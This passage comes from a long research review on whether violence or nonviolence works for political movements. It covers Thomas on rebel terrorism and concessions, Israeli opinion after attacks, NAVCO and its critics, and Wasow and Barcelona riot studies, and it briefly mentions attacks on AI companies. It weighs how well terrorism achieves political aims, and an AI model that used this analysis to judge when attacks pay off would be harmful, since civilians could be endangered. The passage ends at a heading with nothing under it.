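Concessions followed a similar pattern. Governments granted substantial or complete concessions 1.38 times as often after five attacks as after none, and 1.89 times as often after ten. These might have been minor favours, such as a new venue for talks or a delivery of food, so Thomas also counted political concessions alone. The effect was smaller but still statistically significant, with governments granting political concessions about 1.6 times as often after ten attacks as after none.

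Thomas argues that terrorism gives rebels a "power to hurt" that the state cannot match. When a government fails to protect people who cooperate with it, they turn to the rebels. If it retaliates indiscriminately, it pushes even more people towards the rebels. As the government loses control of the population, bargaining becomes more attractive. She gives the example of Boko Haram, the Islamist group in Nigeria. By 2013, its attacks and the army's violent response had led the government to repeatedly offer talks, though the offers did not end the war.

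Thomas's largest estimates are less certain because they rest on few cases. The groups averaged 0.36 attacks a month, so months with ten or 20 attacks were rare. Rebels may also attack more when they already expect talks, to improve their bargaining position. Thomas compares attacks with the next month's events, but this only partly solves the problem because talks can take longer than a month to arrange. She also notes that Kathleen Cunningham, who studied movements for self-determination, found that violence brought more concessions only in the year a civil war began.

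Thomas and Fortna can both be right, because they measured different things. The database Thomas used counts assassinations of officials and attacks on facilities as terrorism, and by that standard 45 of her 106 groups used it. Fortna counted only indiscriminate campaigns with many casualties. Thomas's argument depends on rebels choosing their victims, and she accepts that indiscriminate terrorism can be counterproductive.

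The two studies also covered different lengths of time and measured different outcomes. Suppose a government holds talks with a rebel group in five separate months over ten years, grants a few of its demands to reduce the violence, and never signs a settlement. Thomas would record five months of talks and several concessions, while Fortna would record a long war without an agreement. Longer wars give rebels more months in which they could be offered talks, so the survival Fortna describes may produce some of the gains Thomas counts.

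Thomas's measure is more relevant to a movement that wants a change in the law, because a government can change a policy without losing a war. But the groups she studied were already fighting civil wars, and a rebel army that adds terrorism to its other methods can threaten a government's hold on the country. Abrahms found that attacks on civilians did not bring concessions, but he left groups in long civil wars out of his 2012 sample. Thomas suggests that this may explain why their results differ.

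### Voters who lived near the attacks

When a government is in no danger of losing territory, attacks on civilians would have to work mainly through voters. Gould and Klor (2010), in *Does terrorism work?*, tested this in Israel using surveys from before six parliamentary elections between 1988 and 2006. The surveys asked Jewish Israelis whether they would give up territory to the Palestinians in return for peace. The share who agreed rose from 39% to 57% over those years.

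Attacks also became more frequent, but two trends rising together don't show that one caused the other. Gould and Klor therefore divided the country into 18 subdistricts and tested whether opinion changed differently where attacks had recently killed more civilians. They allowed for lasting differences between places, shifts in national opinion between elections, and each person's age, education, religious observance and background. Opinion in a subdistrict did not predict later attacks there, which makes it less likely that attackers were choosing places where opinion was already changing.

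Deaths from local attacks made people more willing to give up territory, up to about 5.3 deaths per 100,000 residents in the year before an election. Beyond that, each additional death reduced support for concessions, and above 10.5 deaths per 100,000, residents were less willing to concede than if there had been no attacks. Only seven of the 102 combinations of place and election exceeded 5.3, and only Jerusalem in 2003 exceeded 10.5. In 2003, the most violent of the six election years, attacks made the median respondent 4.2 percentage points more likely to support concessions.

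Gould and Klor suggest that people may try to placate attackers after a few attacks, but may decide after many that the attackers are too extreme to placate. Abrahms gives a similar explanation for why attacks on civilians fail, but in his account the public reaches this conclusion much sooner.

The same attacks also raised support for right-wing parties, which had traditionally opposed giving up territory. Berrebi and Klor had earlier found the same shift in actual election results from 240 municipalities and local councils. Gould and Klor reconcile this shift with the greater willingness to give up territory by arguing that the parties themselves had moved. In 1988 the platform of Likud, the main right-wing party, ruled out any division of the land, but by 2009 it accepted territorial concessions in return for a reliable peace. On their account, attacks made security the main issue, which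 helped the right win votes and left it free to move towards the centre. They point out that a Likud-led government withdrew from Gaza in 2005.

That explanation is plausible, but their method cannot confirm it. Because they removed changes in national opinion, they measured only how people near an attack came to differ from people further away. If a bombing in Jerusalem hardened opinion equally across the country, their results would not show it. Party platforms are national too, and Likud's could have changed for many reasons other than terrorism.

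The finding on territory has also failed one attempt at replication. Caine (2022), in *Does Terrorism Work?*, a master's project at Simon Fraser University, extended the study period to 2015 and found no significant effect of attacks on attitudes before 2005, though he did find effects afterwards. His methods differed from the original study's. He could not find the original attack data, so he built his own database, which included attacks that killed nobody, and he measured each person's distance from the attacks instead of using subdistricts. These differences may explain his result, but a real effect should usually still appear after a reasonable change of measure. Caine also cites research by Canetti, Hall and others in which Israelis with more exposure to political violence preferred military action to compromise.

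Broader evidence supports the shift to the right. Godefroidt's *How Terrorism Does (and Does Not) Affect Citizens' Political Attitudes* combined about 325 studies with more than 400,000 respondents and found that terrorism is associated with slightly more hostility to outsiders, more conservative views and more support for the country's leaders. The associations were stronger in studies of Israel, the United States and Islamist violence, so they may be weaker for other causes and in other places.

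Gould and Klor write that peaceful diplomacy might have achieved more for the Palestinians than terrorism did, and that the political gains may not have been worth the harm the violence did to the Palestinians themselves. Their study compares places that suffered more attacks with places that suffered fewer, so it cannot show what a peaceful campaign would have achieved.

### Concessions that go to the supporters

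Coe, Schram and Yoo offer another explanation for why governments sometimes make concessions although terrorist groups almost never get what they demand. They think the gains go to the groups' supporters. A terrorist group depends on a wider population for money, shelter, recruits, silence and social status. By giving that population part of what it wants, a government can weaken support for the group and make the group easier to defeat.

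They work this out with a mathematical model in which a government, a group and its supporters disagree about a single policy. In each round the government sets the policy, the supporters decide how much to help the group, and the group decides whether to attack. More help raises the group's chance of overthrowing the government, though that chance may be tiny.

Suppose policy runs on a scale where the government wants 0, the supporters want 3 and the group wants 10. The supporters are closer to the government than to the group, so they would be worse off if the group won. They can still gain by threatening to back the group for one round whenever the government sets the policy below 3.

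If the government refuses to concede until after a round of attacks, it saves 3 units but suffers the attacks' damage and risks losing power. If the group has a 1% chance of winning and each future round counts for 90% as much as the one before, a defeated government would lose 7 extra units a round, or 70 in total, so a 1% risk of defeat is an expected loss of 0.7. The expected saving from refusing is just under 3, so the government will concede if the attacks do at least 2.3 units of damage.

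If the group instead wants the policy at 20, defeat is worse for the government. The 1% risk of defeat is now equivalent to a loss of 1.7 units, and attacks need to do only about 1.3 units of damage. Moderate supporters can therefore benefit more from an extreme group than from a moderate one, even though they dread its victory. Coe and colleagues compare this to nuclear brinkmanship, in which one side raises the risk of a disaster that neither side wants.

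The threat works only if the attacks would hurt the government enough and the government cannot punish supporters so severely that backing the group leaves them worse off. The supporters must also be too weak for a full rebellion, or they might try that instead. In the basic model, all sides know one another's aims and strength, so the threat is enough and no attack happens. Attacks occur once the sides are uncertain about one another.

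To test the idea, Coe and colleagues looked at Hamas and at the Provisional Irish Republican Army (IRA), which fought British rule in Northern Ireland. Hamas wanted to replace Israel with an Islamist state. Even at the height of the second intifada, the much bloodier Palestinian uprising that began in 2000, 76% of Palestinians preferred two states or a single state that both sides had agreed to. Palestinian opinion and the level of violence both changed with Israel's policy:

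| | Peace process (1993–2000) | Second intifada (2000–early 2005) | Gaza withdrawal (2005) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palestinians who supported negotiations or a ceasefire | 70% | 50% | 78% |
| Palestinians who supported attacks on Israeli civilians | 29% | 53% | 41% |
| Israelis killed per year | 43 | 190 | 51 |

Support for violence and violence itself were both lower in the first and last of these periods, when Israel made concessions. After the Gaza withdrawal, 57% of Palestinians named armed attacks as the most important reason for it, while 15% chose the reason Israel's prime minister had given, preserving a Jewish majority. These polls show what Palestinians believed, which is what matters for whether they backed the attacks, but they don't show why Israel withdrew.

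The IRA wanted Northern Ireland to leave the United Kingdom and join the Irish Republic. Shortly before the Good Friday Agreement of 1998, only 46% of Catholics there called British withdrawal essential to a peace deal, while 78% said the same of a bill of rights guaranteeing equality. The agreement gave them equal rights, police reform and a local government with its own powers, and kept Northern Ireland in the United Kingdom until majorities on both sides of the border voted otherwise. Irish republican paramilitaries killed an average of about 60 people a year from the late 1970s to 1993, and fewer than ten each year from 1999.

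Both histories fit the model, but they are weak tests of it. Coe and colleagues chose the two cases because good polling existed for them. The IRA first declared a ceasefire in 1994, four years before the agreement, so less violence may have made concessions easier to grant. Neither case includes a similar population that pressed for the same changes peacefully. Coe and colleagues claim only that violence can extract concessions, and say that nothing guarantees these will outweigh what the supporters suffer during the campaign.

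### Being able to continue and being able to stop

In all of these accounts, as in Pape's, violence can coerce a government only if the government expects more attacks if it refuses and fewer if it gives way. To make the threat credible, a group needs people, money and places to hide. In Thomas's data, a single attack barely changed the chance of talks, and the large effects came only after many attacks in one month. In Coe and colleagues' model, the supporters must be able to set off new attacks whenever the government goes back on a concession.

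A group's promise to stop attacking is harder to make believable. A government that concedes and is attacked anyway gains nothing, and its voters will remember that. Israel's withdrawal from Gaza is an example. Caine, drawing on studies by Rynhold and Waxman, reports that most Israelis at first thought the withdrawal had worked, because attacks declined. In June 2006 Hamas captured an Israeli soldier, Gilad Shalit. Support for a further withdrawal, from parts of the West Bank, fell from about 50% to less than 20%. Hamas later took control of Gaza, and by July 2020 Israel's foreign ministry had counted more than 12,000 rockets fired from there since 2006.

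In 2005, between 60% and 70% of Palestinians opposed further attacks from Gaza as long as Israel left it completely, and 86% expected Israel to reoccupy Gaza or launch a large military operation there if the rockets continued. They could withdraw their approval, but they could not make Hamas stop. Coe and colleagues acknowledge that both Hamas and the IRA carried out unpopular attacks to wreck peace agreements. A promise made on behalf of a group's supporters is therefore only as reliable as their control over its armed members.

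The IRA's weapons caused a similar problem after 1998. Almost three-quarters of Northern Irish Catholics wanted the paramilitaries to give up at least some of their arms before the new local government took office, but almost two-thirds opposed full disarmament by then. Coe and colleagues take this to mean that Catholics saw the remaining weapons as a guarantee that the other side would keep its word. Those weapons also gave the other side reason to doubt that the violence was over.

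Governments also worry about how a concession will affect other groups. Thomas describes how Israel negotiated a ceasefire with Hamas after a series of attacks in 2012, while Hamas's rival Fatah had made no progress by peaceful means. Some Fatah members said that this might make them reconsider nonviolence. A government that rewards one group's attacks may therefore encourage others to attack, which gives it a reason to refuse even a small demand.

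The public may also fail to tell a movement's factions apart. Gould and Klor found that deaths caused by Islamist groups had about the same effect on Israeli opinion as deaths from all attacks, perhaps because people often did not know who was responsible. If voters judge a whole cause by its latest bombing, one faction cannot earn their trust by keeping its own promise while another goes on attacking.

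## Do nonviolent campaigns succeed more often than violent ones?

Political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared violent and peaceful campaigns worldwide. The studies of rebel groups and of Israeli voters had no peaceful campaigns to compare with the violent ones.

Chenoweth was at first sceptical that nonviolent resistance worked, according to Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025). At a workshop in 2006, Chenoweth read case studies of unarmed movements that had brought down rulers in Serbia and the Philippines, but kept thinking of movements that had failed, such as the Tiananmen Square protests in China. Stephan, who was also there, challenged Chenoweth to design a proper test.

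Stephan and Chenoweth built the Nonviolent and Violent Campaigns and Outcomes dataset (NAVCO), whose first version covers 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006. Their 2008 paper, *Why Civil Resistance Works*, reported that 53% of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. Their 2011 book of the same title made the finding famous.

### What the dataset counts

A campaign in NAVCO is a continuous series of visible actions towards one political aim. It may last days or years, and it has recognisable leaders, unlike a spontaneous riot. Nearly all the campaigns aimed to remove a government, end a foreign occupation or secede. Chenoweth and Stephan call all three goals maximalist, including the territorial ones that Abrahms counted separately.

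Stephan and Chenoweth drew the nonviolent cases from the literature on unarmed resistance, checked them against encyclopedias and case studies, and asked experts what was missing. They count a campaign as nonviolent if it relied mainly or entirely on unarmed methods, and as violent if it committed "a significant amount of violence". The violent cases came mostly from a database of civil wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths, so the comparison is between mass protest movements and insurgent armies. Stephan and Chenoweth note that terrorist groups have done much worse than the violent campaigns in their data, and that they did not directly compare terrorism with nonviolence.

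In the 2008 article, a campaign succeeded if it reached its stated goal within two years of ending and had a discernible effect on the outcome. The book allowed only one year from the campaign's peak. By that rule, India's independence movement was only a partial success, because the British took longer than a year to leave. Campaigns that won something substantial but fell short of their goal, such as local autonomy instead of independence, counted as limited successes. Stephan and Chenoweth scored campaigns that were still running in 2006 as failures.

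Chenoweth (2020), in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, extended the count to 628 campaigns up to 2019, of which 325 were nonviolent and 303 violent. The 565 that had ended turned out as follows:

| Outcome | Nonviolent campaigns | Violent campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 51% | 26% |
| Limited success | 16% | 12% |
| Failure | 33% | 61% |

### Why unarmed campaigns might have an advantage

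Chenoweth and Stephan explain the difference partly by how easy nonviolent campaigns are to join. Commons Library, a website for campaigners, lists moral, physical, informational and commitment barriers as lower for unarmed movements. A marcher does not have to be willing to kill or fit enough to fight, can find out about a march without contacting an underground cell, and can go home afterwards. So nonviolent movements tend to be larger and to attract a wider mix of people.

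A large, mixed movement is more likely to include friends and relatives of the people who keep a government in power. In 2000, Serbian police ignored an order to fire on a crowd in Belgrade. Chenoweth told Harvard Magazine that some of them later said they thought they had seen a friend or cousin in it. Civilians can defect too. In South Africa, many white business owners came out against apartheid after strikes, boycotts and sanctions.

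Stephan and Chenoweth also apply the theory Abrahms used, that people infer a group's aims from the effects of its actions. Officials who face an armed movement may conclude that it wants them dead and would kill them even if they changed sides. They have less reason to fear defeat by an unarmed movement.

Finally, they argue that repression is more likely to backfire when its targets are unarmed. One of their cases is East Timor, which Indonesia invaded in 1975. By 1980 the Indonesian army had destroyed most of the armed resistance, and nearly a third of the population had died. The surviving guerrilla commander, Xanana Gusmão, rebuilt the movement with armed, diplomatic and clandestine wings, and the clandestine wing began organising peaceful protests in 1988. In November 1991, Indonesian troops killed more than 200 people in a peaceful funeral procession. A British filmmaker's footage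 of the massacre caused outrage abroad. After Indonesia's dictator, Suharto, fell in 1998, his successor allowed a referendum, and almost 80% of voters chose independence.

The East Timorese used both violent and nonviolent resistance against Indonesia, which makes the comparison useful, but Indonesia's government had changed by the time they won. Indonesians had brought down Suharto in a largely nonviolent struggle, and his fall opened the way to the referendum. The guerrillas also never disbanded. They stayed in their camps on Gusmão's orders when pro-Indonesian militias rampaged after the vote, and an Australian-led force moved in.

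The statistics support parts of this explanation better than others. In the 2008 data, nonviolent campaigns that faced government violence had more than six times the odds of full success that violent campaigns had. But repression made no significant difference to the outcome within either group. Unarmed movements seem to survive repression better than armed ones, but these results don't show that they gain from it.

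The results on defections are also mixed. Among nonviolent campaigns, those in which large parts of the security forces stopped obeying orders had about 46 times the odds of success of those without such defections. That estimate comes from only 94 campaigns, so the exact figure is unreliable. Stephan and Chenoweth found no significant evidence that nonviolent campaigns caused more defections than violent ones. They suggest that their measure missed civil servants and other civilians who changed sides, as in many of the European revolutions of 1989. They also acknowledge that their data do not record the order of events, so soldiers may have stopped obeying because they could see that the government was about to fall.

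### The 3.5% figure

In a 2013 talk, Chenoweth said that no government in the data had survived once 3.5% of its population had joined a campaign's peak event. The figure refers to the people at a single event, usually a mass demonstration, not to everyone who took part over the years. In the United States, 3.5% would be nearly 12 million people.

Activists have since treated 3.5% as a target. Chenoweth has repeatedly warned against this, and in *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule* (2024) calls the figure a description of past movements. Bahrain's uprising of 2011–2014 failed even though more than 6% of the population took part at its peak, and Harvard Magazine adds Brunei as a second exception. Most successful nonviolent movements never reached 3.5%.

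Even without the exceptions, the 3.5% figure would not show that turnout causes victory. Chenoweth notes that a huge crowd usually reflects much wider public support, and that organisation and momentum often come first. A movement with all of these might win with a smaller crowd, while one that used social media to gather 3.5% of the population for an afternoon might lack them and lose. The movements in the data also grew before anyone had heard of the rule, so nobody knows whether it would hold for movements trying to meet it.

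### Falling success rates

The success rate of nonviolent campaigns peaked at 65% in the 1990s and has been below 34% since 2010, a figure Chenoweth also gave Harvard Magazine in 2025. *Updating nonviolent campaigns*, which describes a version of NAVCO that runs to 2013, dates the start of the decline to 2001. Since 2010, 8% of violent campaigns have succeeded, so nonviolent campaigns now succeed about four times as often, compared with twice as often over the whole period.

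A bleaker figure comes from Chenoweth's Harvard lab. Governments have defeated about 90% of mass movements for democracy since 2010, according to the Ash Center's *Episode One*, a 2024 podcast page. That figure covers only pro-democracy movements and may use a different test of success, so it does not necessarily contradict the other figure.

Chenoweth's explanation has shifted in emphasis. In 2020 they accepted that governments might have become better at anticipating and suppressing protest, but saw little historical support for blaming more entrenched regimes or America's retreat from promoting democracy. They found changes in the movements themselves more convincing:

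- The average campaign's peak event drew 2.7% of the population in the 1990s but only 1.3% after 2010.
- Organisers relied on street demonstrations, which social media had made easy to call, and neglected strikes and other kinds of noncooperation that do more economic damage.
- More than half of the nonviolent movements of the 2010s had a violent fringe, up from about a third in earlier decades.

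By 2025 Chenoweth put more weight on governments' role in the declining success of nonviolent campaigns. Autocrats have learned to train their forces not to sympathise with crowds and to purge officers they doubt, and some bring in foreign troops, as Bahrain did with Saudi soldiers. Defections, especially from security forces, have become rarer. If this is the main reason for the decline, a large turnout alone will help less than it used to, because it worked partly by winning over soldiers and police.

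### The failures nobody wrote down

The most damaging criticism of NAVCO is that it probably leaves out many peaceful campaigns that failed. A war with 1,000 deaths is recorded whoever wins, and so is a peaceful movement that topples a dictator, but a peaceful movement that the police break up in its first month may leave little record. *Civil resistance in the streetlight* (Dworschak, 2023) describes this problem.

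He found good reason to worry about Chenoweth and Stephan's sources. One of their main sources for nonviolent cases was a study of countries that had moved from autocracy to democracy, which would naturally feature movements that won. Another was a bibliography that emphasised British examples and excluded works in languages other than English.

Fabrice Lehoucq searched South America for campaigns missing from NAVCO and found 13 that he thought met its criteria. Eleven were nonviolent, and three of those (27%) had succeeded, about the same rate as for violent campaigns. Alexei Anisin has argued that the dataset omits failed nonviolent revolutions and many successful violent ones, both of which would inflate the gap in success rates. He also criticised its limited time span and the way it sorts campaigns into violent and nonviolent.

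Chenoweth and Stephan had themselves called the bias towards success their study's major limitation in 2008, and said they had asked leading experts to look for failures they had overlooked. In the book, they tested an extreme case by treating half of the violent campaigns as failed nonviolent ones, and violence still did not appear more effective. Dworschak accepts this as a useful first step but objects that the test did not account for other differences between the campaigns. Chenoweth agreed in a 2016 reply to Lehoucq that the first version had missed some cases, as first versions usually do, but thought Lehoucq might have used different criteria for inclusion.

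The data probably leave out failed violent campaigns as well. An armed group that the police break up after a few attacks never comes near 1,000 battle deaths. Jones and Libicki found that policing ended about 40% of the terrorist groups they studied, and few of those groups would qualify for NAVCO. Nobody knows whether small violent campaigns that failed outnumber small nonviolent ones that failed.

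Failures missing from the earlier data could also explain part of the decline in nonviolent campaigns' success rate since the 1990s. Chenoweth notes that the internet has made it easier to learn of campaigns that would once have gone unreported. If researchers now record more of the failures, the measured success rate would fall even if campaigns succeeded as often as before. This would not explain why violent campaigns have also become less successful, since their failures were always easier to see.

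### How much violence a "nonviolent" campaign can contain

Many campaigns that NAVCO classes as nonviolent included violence by some participants. Chenoweth estimates that about 40% had a violent fringe. Abbs and Gleditsch, in *Ticked off, but scared off?*, matched the campaigns to a separate database of social conflict and found that half of them had more than two recorded riots. About 88% of the riots in that database were spontaneous, with no identifiable organiser.

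Critics say that this makes the headline comparison misleading, because it credits nonviolence with victories in which stone-throwing or arson may have helped. NAVCO's two labels separate movements that were mostly unarmed from armed ones, so the successes of the unarmed movements don't show that strict nonviolence was necessary or that riots helped. Abbs and Gleditsch found that campaigns were more likely to collapse when rioting increased.

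### How much of the gap survives

Unarmed and armed campaigns also differ in ways other than tactics. Nonviolent campaigns became common towards the end of the twentieth century, when both kinds were more likely to succeed than before. The selection effect may apply here too, if people choose to march when they expect the government to give way and take up arms when they don't.

Chenoweth argues that nonviolent campaigns also win against strong or harsh governments, and that they still succeed more often than violent ones after accounting for the regime's type, military strength and use of repression. The book's evidence for this is eight statistical models, each controlling for a different list of differences between campaigns.

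Dworschak reran all eight analyses with the original data and got the same estimates. But in three of them, including the fullest, the advantage of nonviolence by itself was not statistically significant, meaning that chance could easily have produced it. The book had marked these results as highly significant, but according to a footnote, the marking referred to the joint effect of nonviolence and the number of participants.

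He then took the fullest model in which the advantage was still statistically significant, though only by a lenient standard, and added made-up failures that resembled the real ones. In most of his 10,000 simulations, adding a single failed nonviolent campaign made the advantage insignificant even by that standard.

Dworschak's test is less damaging than it sounds. It shows that the book's estimate was too imprecise to prove much once it allowed for other differences between campaigns. But the gap in success rates is large. Among the 134 campaigns with complete data, which are the ones the model covers, 29 of the 50 nonviolent campaigns succeeded (58%), compared with 23 of the 84 violent ones (27%). One more failure would lower the nonviolent rate to 57%, and it would take about 56 to lower it to 27%.

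He also reported the results more simply, as the gap in success rates between otherwise similar campaigns. The ranges below come from his standard errors, except the first row's, which comes from the raw counts.

| Differences allowed for | Nonviolent advantage (percentage points) | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | 14 to 47 |
| Country and campaign traits | 34 | 16 to 51 |
| Country and campaign traits, continent, decade | 26 | 6 to 46 |
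| Country and campaign traits, number of participants | 20 | 1 to 40 |
| All of these | 12 | −10 to 33 |

The gap in success rates does not shrink at all after allowing for the country's population, military capability and level of democracy, whether the government used violence against the campaign, and what the campaign wanted. Allowing for where and when the campaign took place shrinks the gap somewhat, and allowing for the number of participants shrinks it the most.

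Researchers face a dilemma over whether to control for campaign size. If nonviolence works because it attracts more people, then comparing campaigns of equal size removes much of the effect they want to measure, and the estimates of 26 and 34 points are closer to the truth. But causation may also run the other way. A cause that is already popular can draw large crowds, while an unpopular one may have only a few committed supporters, some of whom turn to violence. In that case popularity explains both the tactics and the victory, and the smaller estimates are closer. Dworschak thinks both explanations are probably true.

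He also found that the larger estimates would become statistically insignificant if campaigns differed in some unrecorded way that was about as closely related to their tactics and results as their goals were. Popularity before the campaign began could easily be that closely related, and nobody has measured it for 323 campaigns since 1900.

Chenoweth and Stephan tried to avoid such problems by using factors that should affect a campaign's success only through its choice of tactics. Natural experiments with rainfall rely on the same principle. Their factors included the country's level of democracy and its military power. As Dworschak points out, these probably affect a campaign's success directly, so the technique cannot remove the selection effect here.

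The advantage may also depend on who is protesting. Inkstick Media's *The limits of non-violence* describes a study in which Devorah Manekin and Tamar Mitts added participants' ethnicity to the data. Among movements from a country's dominant ethnic group, nonviolent ones were roughly 20% more likely to succeed than violent ones. Among ethnic minority movements there was no difference, and both kinds usually failed. In survey experiments, Americans rated the same peaceful march as more violent when the marchers were Black, and peaceful conduct cannot win over onlookers who see it as violent.

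Dworschak concludes that the book does not provide robust statistical evidence that nonviolence works better. He adds that this does not mean violence works better, and that his results suggest at most no difference between the two. That last point seems too cautious. All five estimates in the table favour nonviolence, and so did 93% of the estimates when he redrew the sample at random 10,000 times, allowing for participation. Nonviolence probably has an advantage in campaigns to change a government or a border, though it could be much smaller than the famous two-to-one ratio. No version of the data suggests that violence improves the odds.

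### A law is a different kind of goal

Hardly any of this evidence concerns campaigns to change a law. Chenoweth (2010) said in slides also titled *Why Civil Resistance Works* that the project did not examine civil rights or anti-war campaigns. NAVCO leaves out the American civil rights movement, probably the best-known nonviolent campaign for legislation in any democracy. For the same reason, it leaves out thousands of other campaigns that Chenoweth counts since 1900, for causes such as labour rights, environmental justice and corporate accountability.

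They have given practical reasons for this choice. Most data on wars cover conflicts over control of a state or territory, so unarmed campaigns with the same aims were the natural comparison. Good data on other campaigns are also scarce. Chenoweth has also warned that the 3.5% figure may not apply to reform movements.

NAVCO's mechanism applies only partly to reform campaigns. A movement to remove a dictator may need soldiers to disobey, but a movement for a regulation needs votes in a legislature or council. Residents near St. Louis, for example, replaced their councillors over a data centre at an ordinary election. Unarmed campaigns should still find it easier to recruit people, but those recruits can get results without bringing the country to a halt.

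Democracy might improve a campaign's chances. In the 2008 study, each extra point on a 21-point scale of democracy raised the odds of success by 23% for nonviolent campaigns and 7% for violent ones. But in the book's two fullest models, which pool both kinds of campaign, democracy made no significant difference. The 2008 result also describes attempts to overthrow or secede from a democratic state, which are far more drastic than lobbying one.

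The insurgencies in NAVCO are an equally poor comparison, because they could threaten a government's hold on its territory. Individuals and small cells have carried out the attacks on AI companies and their suppliers, and the record of such attackers is closer to that of the groups Abrahms studied.

Some datasets do cover protests with smaller demands. *Protests* (Cantoni, Kao and colleagues, 2024) compares nine datasets on protest around the world, and two of these come closest to what is needed. Mass Mobilization covers 162 countries from 1990 to 2014 and records each protest's demand, whether there was violence and how the state responded. The Carnegie data, which start in 2017, record whether an anti-government protest led to a change of policy or leadership.

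A researcher could use Mass Mobilization to check whether governments respond differently to violent and peaceful protests with the same demand. But each entry covers a single protest, so a law that passes two years later would not appear as a response. The dataset also includes only protests with at least 50 participants, so a firebombing by one man would not appear in it. The Carnegie data track outcomes, but Cantoni and colleagues do not list violence among the variables.

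## How does violence change public support and votes?

Legislators depend on voters, so a campaign for a law can suffer badly if violence makes its cause unpopular. Researchers have looked for this effect in election results near riots, in surveys under way when a riot broke out, and in experiments with invented news stories. Most have found that violence reduces support for a cause or leaves it unchanged, but a study of Los Angeles found that it increased support.

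### White voters and the protests of the 1960s

In 1964 Lyndon Johnson, who championed civil rights, beat Barry Goldwater, who promised law and order, in a landslide. Four years later Richard Nixon won the presidency on a promise much like Goldwater's. The political scientist Omar Wasow thinks the protests of those years explain part of this shift. Stanford Social Innovation Review summarises his 2020 study of the political effects of protests led by Black Americans.

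Wasow studied the presidential elections of 1964, 1968 and 1972. He compared counties that had a protest within 100 miles in the two years before an election with similar counties further away, allowing for lasting differences between counties. He focused on counties that were at least 90% white, where the overall result is a good guide to how white people voted. The Democrats' share of the vote rose by about 1.6 percentage points near nonviolent protests and fell by 2.2 to 5.4 points near violent ones, depending on the data and method.

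Few voters saw a protest themselves, so Wasow looked for the link between protests and votes in the news. In almost 275,000 front-page headlines from seven newspapers, he found that headlines about civil rights tended to follow peaceful protests, while headlines about riots followed violent ones. The *New York Times* ran more and longer articles about violent protests, and ran them nearer the front page. But coverage of violent protests had a different subject. In a sample of 3,213 articles from other newspapers, "march" appeared about two and a half times as often in coverage of peaceful protests, and "shot" about three times as often in coverage of violent ones. When the police used violence and the protesters did not, reporters still wrote mainly about rights.

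The evidence for this account has a gap, because Wasow had no county-level record of what voters read or watched. In his monthly data, violent protests also did not help predict how many Americans named crime and disorder as the country's main problem. There may have been no link, or, as he suggests, the two may have risen and fallen too closely together for a monthly test to show which came first.

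### Rain as a substitute for chance

If riots happened mostly where white voters were already leaving the Democrats, Wasow's comparison would make it look as if the riots caused that shift. To address this, he used rain as a natural experiment. After Martin Luther King was assassinated on 4 April 1968, there were 137 violent protests, nearly all within a week, and rain made them less likely.

In a made-up example, 100 counties had heavy rain that week and 100 stayed dry. Of these, 40 of the wet counties and 60 of the dry ones were near a riot. In November, the Democrats' vote share was one percentage point higher in the wet counties. If rain affected the vote only by preventing riots, then a 20-point drop in the chance of a nearby riot raised the Democrats' share by one point, so a nearby riot lowered it by 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5 points.

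Wasow's own estimate was a loss of 5.6 to 7.9 points in counties that were at least 90% white. He also checked whether the November vote was related to rain in April before the assassination or from 11 April to the end of the month, when there were few riots. He found no significant relationship, as one would expect if the riots caused the loss.

The method's weak point is its assumption that rain affected votes only through riots. Suppose, in the example, that a wet April also delayed planting, which hurt farm incomes and moved the vote by half a point. The calculation would divide that half-point by 0.2 as well, making the estimate wrong by 2.5 points. Mellon's *Rain, rain, go away* reviewed 289 studies and found 194 ways weather might break the assumption. Another problem is that neighbouring counties get the same rain and often shift politically in the same direction. *Spurious Weather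 Effects* (2015) found that this can make standard tests detect a nonexistent effect in up to 99% of simulated cases.

Wasow partly answers this criticism by checking other dates, but he covers only two other periods. When he compared counties near the April 1968 riots directly with other counties, without using rainfall, he found that the Democrats lost only 1.6 to 1.8 points. The rainfall estimate is three to five times as large, so the direction of the effect seems more reliable than its size.

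Wasow used an estimate of 1.96 points, close to the smaller one, to test whether the riots decided the 1968 election. He ran 10,000 simulations without the riots, and the Democratic candidate, Hubert Humphrey, won about 75% of them. In the most common outcome, Humphrey gained five states, including Illinois and Ohio, and just enough electoral votes to become president. Wasow assumed that the lost votes went to Nixon. His scenario also requires that nobody killed King, which would have changed the country in other ways besides preventing the riots.

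The study has other limits as evidence about violence in general. The Democrats held the White House in 1968, so some voters may have punished the governing party for the disorder without thinking any worse of civil rights. The study did not use rainfall to test the gain from peaceful protest, so peaceful protests may have taken place where Democratic support was already growing. Ryan Enos, a political scientist, warned in Stanford Social Innovation Review against applying the results to the present, because racial tension was then close to its twentieth-century peak and the destruction was far greater than in recent unrest.

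### Barcelona before and after a riot

*'If a Fight Starts, Watch the Crowd'* (Muñoz and Anduiza, 2019) draws on a survey of 1,500 Barcelona residents that was under way in May 2016 when police evicted squatters from a former bank in the Gràcia district. Protests against the eviction turned into several nights of rioting, with burning barricades, property damage and dozens of wounded protesters and police. The squatters had ties to the 15M movement, a popular and mostly peaceful campaign against austerity that had begun on 15 May 2011.

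The riots were unexpected, so the people interviewed before them should resemble the people interviewed afterwards, and they did on almost every trait the researchers checked. Among those who gave an opinion, the share who sympathised with the 15M fell from 65% before the riots to 55% afterwards. After adjusting for age, district, past vote and how hard each person was to reach, Muñoz and Anduiza estimated a fall of 12 points.

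They also wanted to know who had changed their minds. They grouped people by how they had voted in the previous general election, because asking people after a riot whether they used to support the movement would mix up cause and effect.

| Previous vote | Change in support for the 15M (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Parties close to the movement | −7 |
| Centre-left parties | −15.5 |
| Centre-right and right-wing parties | −13 |
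| Did not vote, or cast a blank ballot | −15.5 |

The movement kept most of its committed supporters but lost more support among people with weaker sympathies or none, whose support it needed in order to grow. Activists could misjudge the effects of a riot, because the people they talk to are the least likely to be put off by it.

Support took several days to fall. Interviews from two days before and after the start of the riots show no loss, but they cover fewer than 100 people. Muñoz and Anduiza accept that they measured the effect of the whole episode, including the eviction, the conduct of the police and the reactions of politicians. Two checks suggest that the riots mattered most. The effect was much larger in the district where they happened, and support for unrelated movements did not change. The survey ended about two weeks after the riots began, too soon to tell whether the movement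 recovered.

The survey measured sympathy for the 15M but not whether people still supported its goals, such as less austerity. A campaign for a law might survive a loss of sympathy if voters still supported the law.

### The case for the other side: Los Angeles, 1992

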